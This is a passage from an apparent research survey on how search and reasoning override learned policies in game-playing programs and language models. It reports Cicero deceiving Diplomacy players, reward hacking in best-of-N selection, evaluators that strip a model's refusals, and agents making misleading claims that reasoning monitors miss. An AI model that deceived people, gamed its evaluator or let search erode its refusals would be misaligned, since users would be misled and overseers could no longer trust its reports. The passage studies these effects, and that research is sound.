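If search improves the match by standing in for human planning, the benefit should be greatest for grandmasters. Two later systems support this.

In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built a program called Allie from 91 million Lichess games. Its network predicts the next move, the result of the game and how long a person would think about the position. Allie runs 50 simulations on average, and more where it predicts a person would think longer. Its policy and value estimates come entirely from human games.

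Search raised the overall share of human moves that Allie matched only from 55.7 to 55.9 percent, and helped mainly with players rated 2300 or more. It had a far larger effect on game results. Zhang and colleagues had four versions of Allie, and the original Maia networks for comparison, play 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Allie was set to play at its opponent's level. Against opponents rated about 2500, it performed like a player rated 2136 when it used its policy alone and like one rated 2528 with search. Across all levels, search reduced the average gap between Allie's strength and its opponents' from 127 rating points to 49. A version that always ran 50 simulations matched human moves equally often but had an average gap of 80 points.

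Search added almost 400 rating points against the strongest opponents, but overall agreement with human moves changed by only 0.2 percentage points. The outcome of a chess game often depends on a few positions, and overrides in those positions barely affect an average over 884,049 positions. A test of honesty or refusal that reports only an average could miss rare but important overrides in the same way.

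*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) takes its evaluations from a conventional engine instead of a human-trained network. Maia-3, a newer Maia network, proposes its 16 most likely moves, and Stockfish scores each one. A small third network then adjusts Maia-3's probabilities. Instead of using a fixed formula to weight the search, it learned from human games how much people's choices depend on what the engine's calculations show. In fast games by players rated above 3000, the match with the players' moves rose from 60.1 to 66.1 percent.

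To find out how much of this came from search, Carlson trained two smaller versions on the same data, one with the engine's scores and one without. The scores reduced the prediction error by 2.3 percent for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1 percent for those rated 2900 to 3000 and by 9.6 percent for those above 3000. Extra training data and the other changes accounted for about half a percent. The scores helped most where Maia-3's top move failed for tactical reasons and the human had avoided it. Below 2800, Carlson had engine scores for only a small part of the data, so the small gains there don't test the effect of search.

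Players who secretly consult an engine would produce the same pattern. Openly declared engines and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules made up at least three quarters of the raw data above 3000. Carlson removed them, but undetected cheats may remain. The Go results are more reassuring. Searching with KataGo barely changed predictions for strong amateurs but reduced the error by about 2 percent for professionals, even in games from 2014 and 2015, when professionals had no program of their own strength to learn from.

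Matilda also shows that play can remain human-like even with a superhuman evaluator. But its third network was trained to predict human moves, so it overrides the human policy only where this improves the prediction. A system that used the same Stockfish scores to win could override the policy even where this made its play less human-like.

### piKL and a fixed anchor

AlphaZero's tree search isn't suited to games in which players move simultaneously or hide information from one another. For these games, Jacob and colleagues developed a family of methods called piKL, in which each player maximises

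expected utility − λ · KL(y, P)

Here y is the player's final policy, and P is an anchor policy learned from human games. This penalty doesn't weaken as the search grows.

The piKL experiments used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. All the players write orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal them at the same time. Only one player can win outright, but hardly anyone can do so without help. The experiments used a version without conversation, in which players can signal their intentions only through their orders.

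On each turn, the program draws up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from the imitation policy, then simulates the turn over 512 rounds. In each one, every player picks a set of orders with a probability that depends on how likely a human would be to choose it and how well it would have done against the other players' choices so far. A value network trained on human games scores the results. The program's final policy is its average over all the rounds. Jacob and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of this average from the anchor is at most D/λ, where D is the highest possible reward. More rounds don't raise this limit, but it is loose. With rewards of at most 1 and λ at 0.1, it allows a divergence of 10, which is enough for the program to routinely choose an action that is very unlikely under the anchor.

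In practice the program stayed much closer. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy did. Against six copies of that policy, it took 21.1 percent of the points, where an equal player would take 14.3 percent. With λ = 0.001, it took 52.7 percent but predicted human orders less accurately. Search without any anchor did worse than the λ = 0.001 version on both measures, taking 46.5 percent of the points and predicting human orders about 6 percent less accurately.

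A weaker anchor always made the chess program stronger over the range that Jacob and colleagues tested, but removing the anchor altogether lowered the program's score in Diplomacy. This is probably because the value of an order in Diplomacy depends on what the other players do, and a planner without an anchor wrongly models people as calculating the way it does.

Programs trained by self-play predicted human orders least accurately, with one matching 29.1 percent of them and another 37.8 percent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found that such programs move away from human play during training even when they start from a human policy.

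### Conventions in Hanabi

The largest loss of human-likeness is in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and the two can exchange only a limited number of hints. They score a point for each card played in the right order, up to 25, but lose all their points after three mistakes. Good partners rely on conventions about what a hint means, so a move that is sensible in itself can mislead a partner who expects the conventional move.

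Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 human games. Their search tries each legal move, plays out many possible continuations in which both players follow the imitation policy, and adds the anchor penalty. In the table, every program plays its first choice, and each score is the average when two copies of the same program play together.

| Program | Match with human moves | Average score |
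|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy alone | 63.6% | 19.7 |
| Search, λ = 2 | 62.4% | 22.9 |
| Search, λ = 1 | 60.2% | 23.4 |
| Search, λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.7 |
| Search, no anchor | 25.3% | 20.0 |

Values in Hanabi run up to 25 points, so these λs aren't comparable with those in Diplomacy. With λ between 10 and 20, the search matched people at least as well as the imitation policy did, and scored higher. It mostly avoided obvious blunders and otherwise kept to the human conventions.

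Without an anchor, the match fell by 38 points, far more than in any of the chess experiments. The simulations often give two hints almost the same value. A search with no anchor then picks whichever scores slightly higher, while a person picks the conventional one. Even a weak anchor makes the search pick the conventional hint in most of these cases, which would explain why the match more than doubles between no anchor and λ = 0.5.

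The score is lower without an anchor partly because each copy plans as though its partner will follow the imitation policy, which is false when the partner is searching too. An anchor keeps both copies close enough to that policy for the assumption to be roughly right. When only one of the two players searched, the score without an anchor was just 0.3 points lower than with λ = 0.5.

### Playing with people

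A program that matches recorded human moves may still cooperate poorly with live partners. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tested a Hanabi program that uses an anchor at three stages: when it models human players, when it learns to cooperate with that model, and when it searches during play. The comparison program had learned to cooperate with a plain imitation policy and used neither an anchor nor search.

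In the first experiment, 56 people of varying skill each played one game with every kind of partner, without knowing which was which. They averaged 17.2 points with the anchored program, 16.7 with the other program and 14.5 with human experts. The difference between the two programs is well within the margin of error. In a second experiment, experts played 224 games, alternating between the programs. They averaged 22.2 points with the anchored program and 21.2 with the other, and got perfect scores in 32 percent and 23 percent of games, respectively. Neither difference quite reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058). The programs also differed in ways other than the anchor, so the experiments can't show how much the anchor contributed.

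Bakhtin and colleagues used human-likeness differently in Diplodocus, a program for Diplomacy without conversation. While planning, it assumes that the players vary in how closely they follow the human policy, with λ from 0.0001 to 0.1. It then chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001, which ties them only loosely to the human policy, except on the first turn, where it uses 0.01 to get more human-like openings. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, its two versions came first and third by rating among players with at least five games. The margins of error are too wide to show that it was better than the best humans there.

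How much human-like play survives in these programs is therefore largely the designer's choice.

### Cicero

Most Diplomacy players negotiate in private before each turn, and they can lie. In November 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, a program that also negotiates, in *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning*. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game.

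Cicero's planner was a form of piKL. Before Cicero sent a message, the planner chose provisional orders for Cicero and orders to seek from the other player. A language model trained on human negotiations then wrote a message to fit those orders. Filters removed messages that made no sense and some that would have damaged Cicero's position, for example by revealing an attack. The planner ran again as negotiations continued, and it could choose different orders from those behind an earlier message.

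Meta's researchers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked to. They said that its messages reflected its plans at the time and that it never intentionally backstabbed anyone, but that it sometimes changed its plans later. On this account, a broken promise is a kind of override, in which further search replaces the plan that the message truthfully described.

Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues rejected this defence in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (2024). Their main example is a game in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea at England's expense, then told England that it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that the move could go ahead. A change of mind can't easily explain this, because the agreement with Germany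 came before the promise to England. In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and later said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Meta's method linked messages to the orders Cicero planned to give. A promise to help if something happens later isn't an order, so a message could fit the current plan and still create a false impression. The girlfriend story was unrelated to any plan. It is the sort of excuse a human player might make, and the language model had learned to write like human players. That falsehood came from the learned policy and didn't require search to override it.

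Tying messages to plans makes the language model's messages match the plan, but it doesn't reward the planner for keeping promises, and nothing else did so directly. A promise could influence the planner only indirectly, through the human-trained anchor, to the extent that people who make such promises usually keep them. To make promises reliable, the developers could have subtracted a penalty from the value of any plan that broke one, or removed such plans from the search.

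Later measurements suggest that Cicero wasn't an especially skilled liar. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans, but it had difficulty deceiving or persuading them and won mostly through strategy. That is compatible with the examples from Park and colleagues, who picked out striking conversations rather than estimating how often they occur.

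Cicero shows that a system can mislead people even when its designers have tied its messages to its plans. It is much weaker evidence on whether search makes a system less honest, because the human players whose games it learned from also broke promises, and a version without a planner might have done the same. A direct test would replay the same negotiations with the planner frozen after each promise, then with the planner free to continue at several values of λ, and count the promises each version broke.

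## Choosing among many language-model outputs

Cicero's planner searched over orders, but most language-model methods search over text. Best-of-N sampling selects among complete answers, while tree search selects among partial ones. Both use the policy to generate candidates and an evaluator to choose among them, as AlphaZero does.

### What happens to a rare behaviour

Suppose a model trained not to invent sources still does so in one answer out of 1,000. The chance that at least one of N answers contains an invented source is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 1.6 percent for 16 answers, 9.5 percent for 100 and 63 percent for 1,000.

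For the same policy, the evaluator determines how often a best-of-1,000 system returns an answer with an invented source. If it scores these answers above all others, perhaps because a precise citation looks convincing, the system returns one 63 percent of the time. If the scores are unrelated to invented sources, the rate stays at 0.1 percent. If it scores these answers below all others, the system returns one only when all 1,000 answers contain an invented source, which in practice never happens.

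Intermediate scores have a less obvious effect. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution of the outputs. When every individual answer is rare, an answer that outscores a fraction u of the policy's answers becomes about

N · u^(N−1)

times as likely as it was under the policy alone. An answer at the 90th percentile becomes 3.9 times as likely when N is 10, but only 0.003 times as likely when N is 100. A behaviour that the evaluator rates as good but not the best therefore becomes more common in small searches and almost disappears in large ones. A developer who tested only single answers and best-of-100 would miss the increase.

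Best-of-N picks the answer with the highest score, however small the margin. AlphaZero, by contrast, needs far more simulations to switch to a slightly better action than to a much better one. If two answers are otherwise equal, even a tiny bias in the evaluator towards longer answers makes best-of-N pick the longer one.

### How far best-of-N moves from the policy

The multiplier in the formula never exceeds N, which is also the limit for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. It leads directly to the KL divergence between the best-of-N outputs and the policy. The policy's own answers are spread evenly over the percentiles, so the best of N answers has density N·u^(N−1) at percentile u. The average logarithm of that density over best-of-N outputs is

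log N − (N−1)/N

This comes to 1.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when N is 10, 3.6 when N is 100 and 5.9 when N is 1,000. Each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3 nats.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. At most, best-of-N always returns the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when N² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1, so that the system rarely draws the same output twice. If no output has a probability above one in a billion, the error at N = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats.

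Long answers will usually meet that condition, but a stock refusal may not. Suppose a policy responds to some request with the same one-sentence refusal 90 percent of the time and with one fixed, compliant answer the rest of the time. If the evaluator scores the compliant answer higher, best-of-1,000 practically always complies. The disposition to refuse is gone, even though the true divergence is only 2.3 nats, well below the 5.9 that the formula gives. A low divergence therefore doesn't prove that a disposition has survived.

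The benefit of increasing N also shrinks quickly. By the evaluator's own scores, best-of-N can beat single answers from the policy in at most N/(N+1) of comparisons, which is 80 percent when N is 4 and 99.9 percent when N is 1,000. Going from 4 to 1,000 adds about 20 percentage points to the maximum win rate but raises the formula's divergence about ninefold.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

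All of this assumes that the evaluator's scores are accurate. When the reward model is imperfect, increasing N in best-of-N can keep raising the chosen answer's score while its true quality falls. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out when this happens. In their setup, every answer has a true quality that is hidden from the system, and a reward model estimates it. They measure the reward model by its mean squared error, ε², over answers drawn from the policy. This measure is common, but rare answers barely affect it. Suppose one answer in 1,000 cites an invented source and is worth 0, but the reward model scores it 1. If the model scores all other answers correctly and below 1, its mean squared error is only 0.001, but best-of-1,000 returns a worthless answer 63 percent of the time.

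Search makes no answer more than N times as likely, so the mean squared error over the answers it returns can reach N·ε² but cannot exceed it. The typical error can therefore grow with the square root of N.

But drawing more answers also has a benefit, which depends on what Huang and colleagues call coverage, or how well the policy's own samples include the answers a better policy would give. They compute it by drawing answers from the better policy and averaging the ratio of each answer's probability under that policy to its probability under the original one. A low number means good coverage. If a model solves a problem correctly 2 percent of the time, and the better policy draws only from those correct solutions, the coverage number C is 50.

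With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, the guarantee for best-of-N is that its answers fall short of the better policy's by at most

C/N + ε·√N

As the system draws more answers, the first term shrinks because a good answer is likelier to be among them, and the second grows because the system finds more of the reward model's mistakes. If C is 50 and ε is 0.01, the bound on the shortfall is lowest, at 0.32, when N is about 460. When N is 10,000, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The bound describes the worst case, and the shortfall may be smaller on ordinary problems, but Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which it does grow with √N.

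They propose a different method, InferenceTimePessimism, which multiplies the probability of each answer by

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

Here β sets how closely the system stays to the policy, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To draw from this distribution, the system generates answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. With scores between 0 and 1, the multiplier can't go much above 1/β, however many answers the system generates. If β is 0.01, the share of answers with invented sources can rise from 0.1 percent to at most about 10 percent.

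Best-of-N uses one number, N, to set both the amount of computation and the distance from the policy. The new method sets them separately, using N for computation and β for distance. For any fixed β, its worst-case guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. With the right β, that guarantee is within a constant factor of the best any method can achieve. But the right β depends on C and ε, which developers usually don't know.

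The experiments are stronger evidence that the method is robust than that it gives better answers. Huang and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using the small model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 answers per problem. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to a single answer, while the new method raised it by 0.9 percent, which is within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1 percent and the new method 12.4 percent. Many of the differences weren't statistically significant, and the researchers used the best β for the new method but didn't tune N for best-of-N.

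### Sampling from a fixed target

Another way to avoid over-optimisation is to stop maximising. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, present QAlign, which aims for a distribution proportional to

P(answer) · exp(score/β)

This is the same formula as for a search with a fixed anchor penalty. QAlign approaches it in small steps, starting with one answer from the model. At each step, it picks a random position in the current answer and has the model rewrite everything from there on. QAlign normally keeps the new version if it scores higher, and if it scores lower, keeps it with a probability that falls exponentially with the drop in score. The rule also includes a small correction for length. After many steps, the versions it has passed through approximate a sample from the target, and QAlign returns the most common final answer among them. For open-ended tasks, it returns the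 version most similar to the others.

More computation brings QAlign closer to a fixed target distribution, while a larger N moves best-of-N further from the policy. Suppose a policy refuses a request 99.9 percent of the time, and a reward model scores compliance one point higher than refusal. With β at 0.5, compliance makes up 0.7 percent of the target distribution, no matter how long QAlign runs. Best-of-1,000 complies 63 percent of the time. QAlign's protection depends on the scale of the scores, though. If compliance scored five points higher than refusal, it would make up about 96 percent of the target distribution.

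Faria and Smith tested QAlign on a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using 1,024 answers per question and a general-purpose reward model. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH500 and TruthfulQA, and the average over these and three other tests. MATH500 contains advanced maths problems, and TruthfulQA uses misleading questions to test whether a model answers truthfully.

| Method | MATH500 | TruthfulQA | Average of five tests |
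|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 31.6 | 45.3 | 53.5 |
| Majority vote, weighted by score | 53.0 | 46.1 | 59.2 |
| Majority vote | 49.4 | 43.7 | 62.3 |
| QAlign | 58.0 | 51.5 | 67.1 |

A plain majority vote doesn't use the reward model, but it still beat best-of-N by 8.8 points on average. QAlign also ends with a vote, so a large part of its 13.6-point lead over best-of-N probably comes from voting. On TruthfulQA, the plain vote did worse than best-of-N and QAlign did clearly better than both, so the sampling itself seems to help there. With a reward model trained specifically for GSM8K, best-of-N was ahead of QAlign for a while, but then its error rate began to rise.

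Faria and Smith also show that best-of-N roughly follows the same target formula, with a β that shrinks as N grows. Their result rests on strong assumptions, including that the scores follow a mixture of bell curves. In their expression for β, going from 10 answers to 10,000 shrinks it by a factor of about 2.7. The same thousandfold increase in simulations weakens AlphaZero's penalty for leaving its policy by a factor of about 32, once the simulations far outnumber the moves. For typical answers, then, best-of-N is a rather inefficient way to override a policy. The danger comes from rare answers with extreme scores, which the bell curves leave out.

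### How many answers to draw

If too large an N does harm, developers need a way to choose it. They can't rely on the score, because it keeps rising after quality has started to fall. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, show how much the best choice varies. They collected 512 answers to each GSM8K question from three small models and ranked them with two reward models, the older OASST and the newer Skywork. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a single answer to best-of-256.

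| Model that writes the answers | With OASST | With Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With the OASST reward model, the best N for Qwen3.5-4B was 1, which means no search. The same reward model helped Gemma-2-2B, so an evaluator can be good enough for one policy and too weak for another. Rajamäe found the same pattern in chess, where improving the prior helped little in positions that the value estimates got wrong.

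To choose N, Schweisthal and colleagues use a set of questions with one graded answer each. They estimate how each graded answer ranks among new answers to the same question, then use that rank to calculate how much more likely best-of-N would make the graded answer. They can then pick the N with the highest estimated accuracy, or follow a more cautious rule that keeps N = 1 unless the data show an improvement with high confidence. For Qwen3.5-4B with OASST, where any search lowers accuracy, the first rule chose a harmful N in 73 percent of trials and lost 0.8 points on average. The cautious rule chose a harmful N in 14 percent of trials and lost 0.2 points on average.

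Large values of N are hard to check this way because the results depend on answers that the policy seldom gives. At N = 256, the 3,973 graded answers gave only about as much information as 25 answers would give about the policy itself. A safety test would have the same problem, since thousands of single answers can measure a model's honesty quite precisely but reveal very little about the honesty of a best-of-256 system built on it.

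### Search that adds a disposition

An evaluator can also supply a disposition that the policy lacks. InferenceGuard, a system from *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), does this with beam search, a simple form of tree search that extends several unfinished answers at once and keeps only the best few. Each answer starts with a safety budget of 10. As the text grows, a learned cost model scores how harmful it is, and InferenceGuard subtracts that cost from the budget. An answer that uses up its budget gets a large penalty, so the search drops it if a safer one is available.

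A small additional network, the critic, uses the language model's internal state to predict whether an unfinished answer will stay within budget and how helpful it will be. If all the candidates fail, the search prevents the model from repeating tokens at the positions where they appeared in the failed attempts.

With InferenceGuard, 91 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers to a standard set of test prompts stayed within budget, even though the model has had no safety training. For Beaver-7B-v3, which has been trained for safety, the figure was 100 percent. Search can therefore make up for much of a policy's lack of safety training, though it did best with the policy that already had it.

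"Almost surely" in the title refers to a theorem that the ideal solution to this search problem stays within budget with probability 1, provided that a solution with finite cost exists. The actual search only approximates that solution, which is why 9 percent of Alpaca's answers went over budget. The theorem also covers only the cost model's scores, not harm itself. Because the same cost model guided the search and graded the results, the test couldn't detect answers whose harm the cost model underrates, which a search is liable to find.

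Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tried something simpler in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for unethical choices. They took agents trained only to score points and added classifiers that predict whether an action involves, say, deception or killing. The new probability of an action is

(1 − α) · P(action) + α · C(action)

where C is a distribution that favours the actions the classifier considers harmless. This involves no lookahead, since the classifiers judge only the actions currently on offer. The table shows results from ten games. Points are percentages of the maximum, and the other columns set an agent that acts at random to 100.

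| Agent | Points | All violations | Power-seeking | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 142 |
| Same agent, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 | 79 |
| Same agent, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 | 65 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 98 |

Each adjusted agent targets a single kind of behaviour, and the totals are averages over such agents. The deception column shows that the classifiers work on their targets. But the agent with α = 0.5 only reduces total violations to the level of random play, and it loses almost half its points. The agent that learned to avoid harm during training commits nearly as few violations and keeps nearly all its points. Training let that agent look for ways to win without doing harm, while the adjusted agent's policy still aims for points by any means, and the adjustment often diverts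 it from its plan.

Averaging also limits how far the classifier can lower the probability of a harmful action. With α at 0.5, an action that the original agent was certain to take keeps a probability of at least one half, however harmful the classifier rates it. A mask or a multiplied penalty could push that probability much lower.

Mujtaba and colleagues also reversed the classifiers' preferences and applied them to the agent trained with a penalty for harm. The agent then committed more violations, and for deception, killing and intended harm it committed almost as many as the agent trained only for points. Whoever controls the evaluator can therefore remove a trained disposition as well as add one.

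### Training a policy for the search that follows

Developers usually train a model as if it will give a single answer, even when they plan to draw several and pick the best. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is suboptimal, and that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce the best policy for any given selection procedure if developers transform the reward in the right way.

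The practical method first replaces each answer's reward with its percentile among the rewards of 100 answers from the original model to the same prompt. It then transforms the percentile with a function that suits the procedure. For best-of-4, e^(10u) works almost as well as the theoretical optimum, where u is the percentile as a fraction. Finally, it trains the policy on the transformed reward, with the usual KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

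The function puts almost all the weight on excellent answers. The reward rises by 147 from the worst answer to the median, and by about 13,900 from the 90th percentile to the top. A policy trained this way gains little by avoiding mediocre or bad answers, because best-of-4 will discard them if at least one of the four is good.

In tests with Google's PaLM 2 models, *InfAlign* raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3 percent for helpful dialogue and up to 8 percent for summaries, compared with the best competing method. The judge was a larger PaLM 2 model, which agrees with human preferences about 77 percent of the time. The experiments didn't examine effects on honesty or refusals. Because of the shape of the reward, a policy whose developers rely on selection to remove bad answers may give more of them when run without that step or with a different evaluator.

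### Tree search over text

Best-of-N spends computation finishing answers that went wrong early. Suppose a good answer needs four good parts, and the model gets each part right 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. On average, it must write 625 complete answers to get one that is fully right. A search that could recognise each good part as it appeared would need an average of five attempts per part, which is as much text as five complete answers. Real gains are smaller, and Beirami and colleagues note that choosing block by block generally matches best-of-N with about a tenth as many candidates.

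Tree search can also make rare behaviours easier to reach. Choosing among five candidates can make a step up to five times as likely, so four such choices in a row can make a particular answer up to 625 times as likely. If the evaluator rewards each step towards a rare behaviour, the behaviour's low probability under the policy therefore protects much less against tree search than against best-of-N with the same amount of computation.

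Partial outputs are hard to evaluate. A chess position contains everything a value network needs to judge who is winning, but the first half of a proof may depend on an idea that appears only in the second half. A language model also has tens of thousands of possible tokens at each step, compared with about 35 moves in chess. The policy rules out most of them, but many of the rest are just different ways of saying the same thing, so much of the search in a tree that branches at every token is wasted on differences that don't matter. Errors also accumulate. An evaluator with an independent 5 percent chance of discarding the right continuation at each step has a 64 percent chance of doing so at least once in 20 steps.

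Developers have trained process reward models, which score unfinished answers, and used them to guide both beam search and Monte Carlo tree search. Faria and Smith cite DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 for the practical limitations of these reward models. Because unfinished text lacks labels, InferenceGuard's critic learns from how complete answers turned out. But the original model wrote those answers, so the critic predicts what will happen if that model continues on its own, much as the early backgammon program judged a move by letting its existing policy play out the game. Ji and colleagues found that adding a safety budget didn't help methods that choose one token at a time, because these methods can't recover once an answer has used up the budget.

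Best-of-N needs only an evaluator for finished answers, and it works without access to the model's weights. Schweisthal and colleagues, who still describe it as a common method in 2026, give the example of a car manufacturer that uses customer feedback to improve an in-car assistant built on another company's model. Here, the company that trained the model has no control over the evaluator that selects among the model's answers.

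## Whether longer reasoning changes refusals and honesty

A chain of thought usually has no outside evaluator to overrule the policy, as best-of-N and tree search do, but it could still change what a model does. Reasoning could help the model identify a harmful request, or lead it to justify helping with one. Researchers test this by giving one model the same questions with and without reasoning, or with different amounts of it, and comparing the answers. So far the results are more encouraging for honesty than for refusal.

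### Dilemmas in which honesty has a price

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, asked models to choose between an honest option and a deceptive one. In one dilemma, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis. You can credit the teammate and lose a raise, or accept the praise and say nothing. The researchers varied the raise from $1,000 to $100,000. They wrote a set of such dilemmas and added similar costs to an existing set.

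They measured each model's answer without reasoning by reading off the probabilities it gave the two options immediately after the question. For the answer with reasoning, they first told the model to deliberate, for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences or with no stated length, and then read off the same probabilities. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash and six open-weight models (which anyone can download) from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

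Without reasoning, the models favoured the honest option about 80 percent of the time, and tended to favour it less when it meant giving up more. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest when it reasoned, but the length of its reasoning made hardly any difference. Reasoning seems to have the opposite effect on people. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments in which time pressure made people more honest.

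Yuan and colleagues doubt that reasoning makes models more honest by turning up good arguments for honesty, because the reasoning often gives little sign of what the model will recommend. They took chains of thought from the largest Gemma model, half ending in honest recommendations and half in deceptive ones, and cut each off before it revealed the decision. They had Gemini 3 Flash guess the outcomes, using three differently worded prompts. It recognised about 97 percent of the honest outcomes but only about 53 percent of the deceptive ones, which is close to chance.

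The reasoning is more informative than that comparison suggests. Out of 100 honest and 100 deceptive chains, the raters would label about 56 as deceptive and be right about 53 of them, or about 95 percent. But they missed nearly half of the deceptive chains, which would be a serious weakness in a monitor that reads a model's reasoning to catch dishonesty. Many of the chains list the advantages and drawbacks of both options without arguing for either.

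The 53 percent also comes from one model. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning chains from Gemma, Qwen and Olmo, cut at 1,000 words, the raters recognised 70 to 81 percent of deceptive outcomes and at least 93 percent of honest ones. Some chains had already revealed the decision by the cut, so the true figure for deception is probably between 53 percent and these higher figures.

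### Why deceptive answers may be less stable

Yuan and colleagues propose that reasoning promotes honesty partly because deceptive answers are less stable. They disturbed the models by rewording the dilemmas, sampling new chains of thought for the same dilemma, and adding random noise to the activations, the numbers a network computes internally. Each disturbance turned deceptive answers into honest ones much more often than the reverse. Writing out a chain of thought may act as another disturbance, shifting the model until it settles on its more stable answer.

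Longer reasoning could make a model more honest even if none of its sentences contains a good argument. Suppose each sentence has a 10 percent chance of switching the model from leaning towards deception to leaning towards honesty, and a 1 percent chance of the reverse. A model that starts out honest 80 percent of the time will be honest 84 percent of the time after four sentences, 89 percent after 16 and 91 percent after 64. If the two probabilities were swapped, longer reasoning would make the model steadily less honest.

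The flip tests are weaker evidence that deception is unstable than they seem, because honest answers were more common to begin with. If a model had an 80 percent chance of answering honestly every time it faced a dilemma, drawing a second answer would flip 80 percent of its deceptive answers and only 20 percent of its honest ones, even if nothing about deception were unstable.

This problem affects two further tests less. In the first, Yuan and colleagues took dilemmas where reasoning had changed the model's answer, half from honest to deceptive and half the reverse, and checked which option the model favoured after each sentence of its reasoning. The smallest Gemma model stayed with the honest option for longer stretches than with the deceptive one.

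For the second test, the researchers took the model's internal state at the end of two chains of reasoning that led to the same kind of recommendation, and moved gradually from one state to the other. In the middle-sized Gemma model, the recommendation stayed the same along every path between two honest chains but along only 84 percent of paths between two deceptive ones. In a small Qwen model, it stayed the same along every path, and a modest difference between honest and deceptive chains appeared only when the researchers added noise. Deceptive chains may therefore be less stable than honest ones in some models, but only slightly so in others.

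Some of the gain in honesty has little to do with the reasoning itself. The instruction to deliberate was often enough to change the answer before the model wrote anything. The models also tended to favour whichever option came last, and reasoning improved honesty more when the deceptive option came last. Some of the dishonest immediate answers may therefore reflect the order of the options more than any disposition to deceive.

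The dilemmas in which reasoning turned a deceptive answer into an honest one also differed from model to model. Yuan and colleagues found that, for an average pair of models, only 17 percent of the dilemmas that changed in at least one model changed in both. One would expect more overlap if reasoning worked by finding the strongest argument in each dilemma.

### Honest advice and honest action

A model that recommends honesty may still mislead people when it is trying to complete a task. Yuan and colleagues measured only recommendations and acknowledge that these don't show what a model would do under stress.

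*Trilemma* (2026) tested agents (models that carry out tasks) in situations where honesty conflicts with confidentiality and getting the work done. In one scenario, Alice and Carol have each privately refused to work with Bob, who can do only one of the tasks. An agent can hide the refusals by claiming that one of the women is well suited to a different task. In some chains of thought, the agent first admits that the claim would contradict what she has said about herself, but ends by calling it truthful or at least defensible. Adding a paragraph to request honesty wasn't enough to resolve the conflict.

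This is the kind of mundane example that Soares's critics asked for, in which a planner reaches a misleading result through steps that each look acceptable. But the experiment didn't compare these agents with ones that acted without reasoning, so we can't tell whether the reasoning led to the false claim or only supplied an excuse for something the agent would have done anyway.

Honesty also includes admitting ignorance, and reasoning can make models worse at this. *UtilityBench* (2026) tested four models on questions they could answer and questions they should decline. With thinking switched on, the models got more of the answerable questions right, but they also attempted more questions overall and declined less reliably when they should have. Whether the gain outweighed the loss varied between models.

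### Predicting a refusal from the first token

A model can err by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which researchers call over-refusal. A change that only makes the model more cautious will reduce the first error and increase the second. If reasoning improves the model's judgment, it should reduce both errors.

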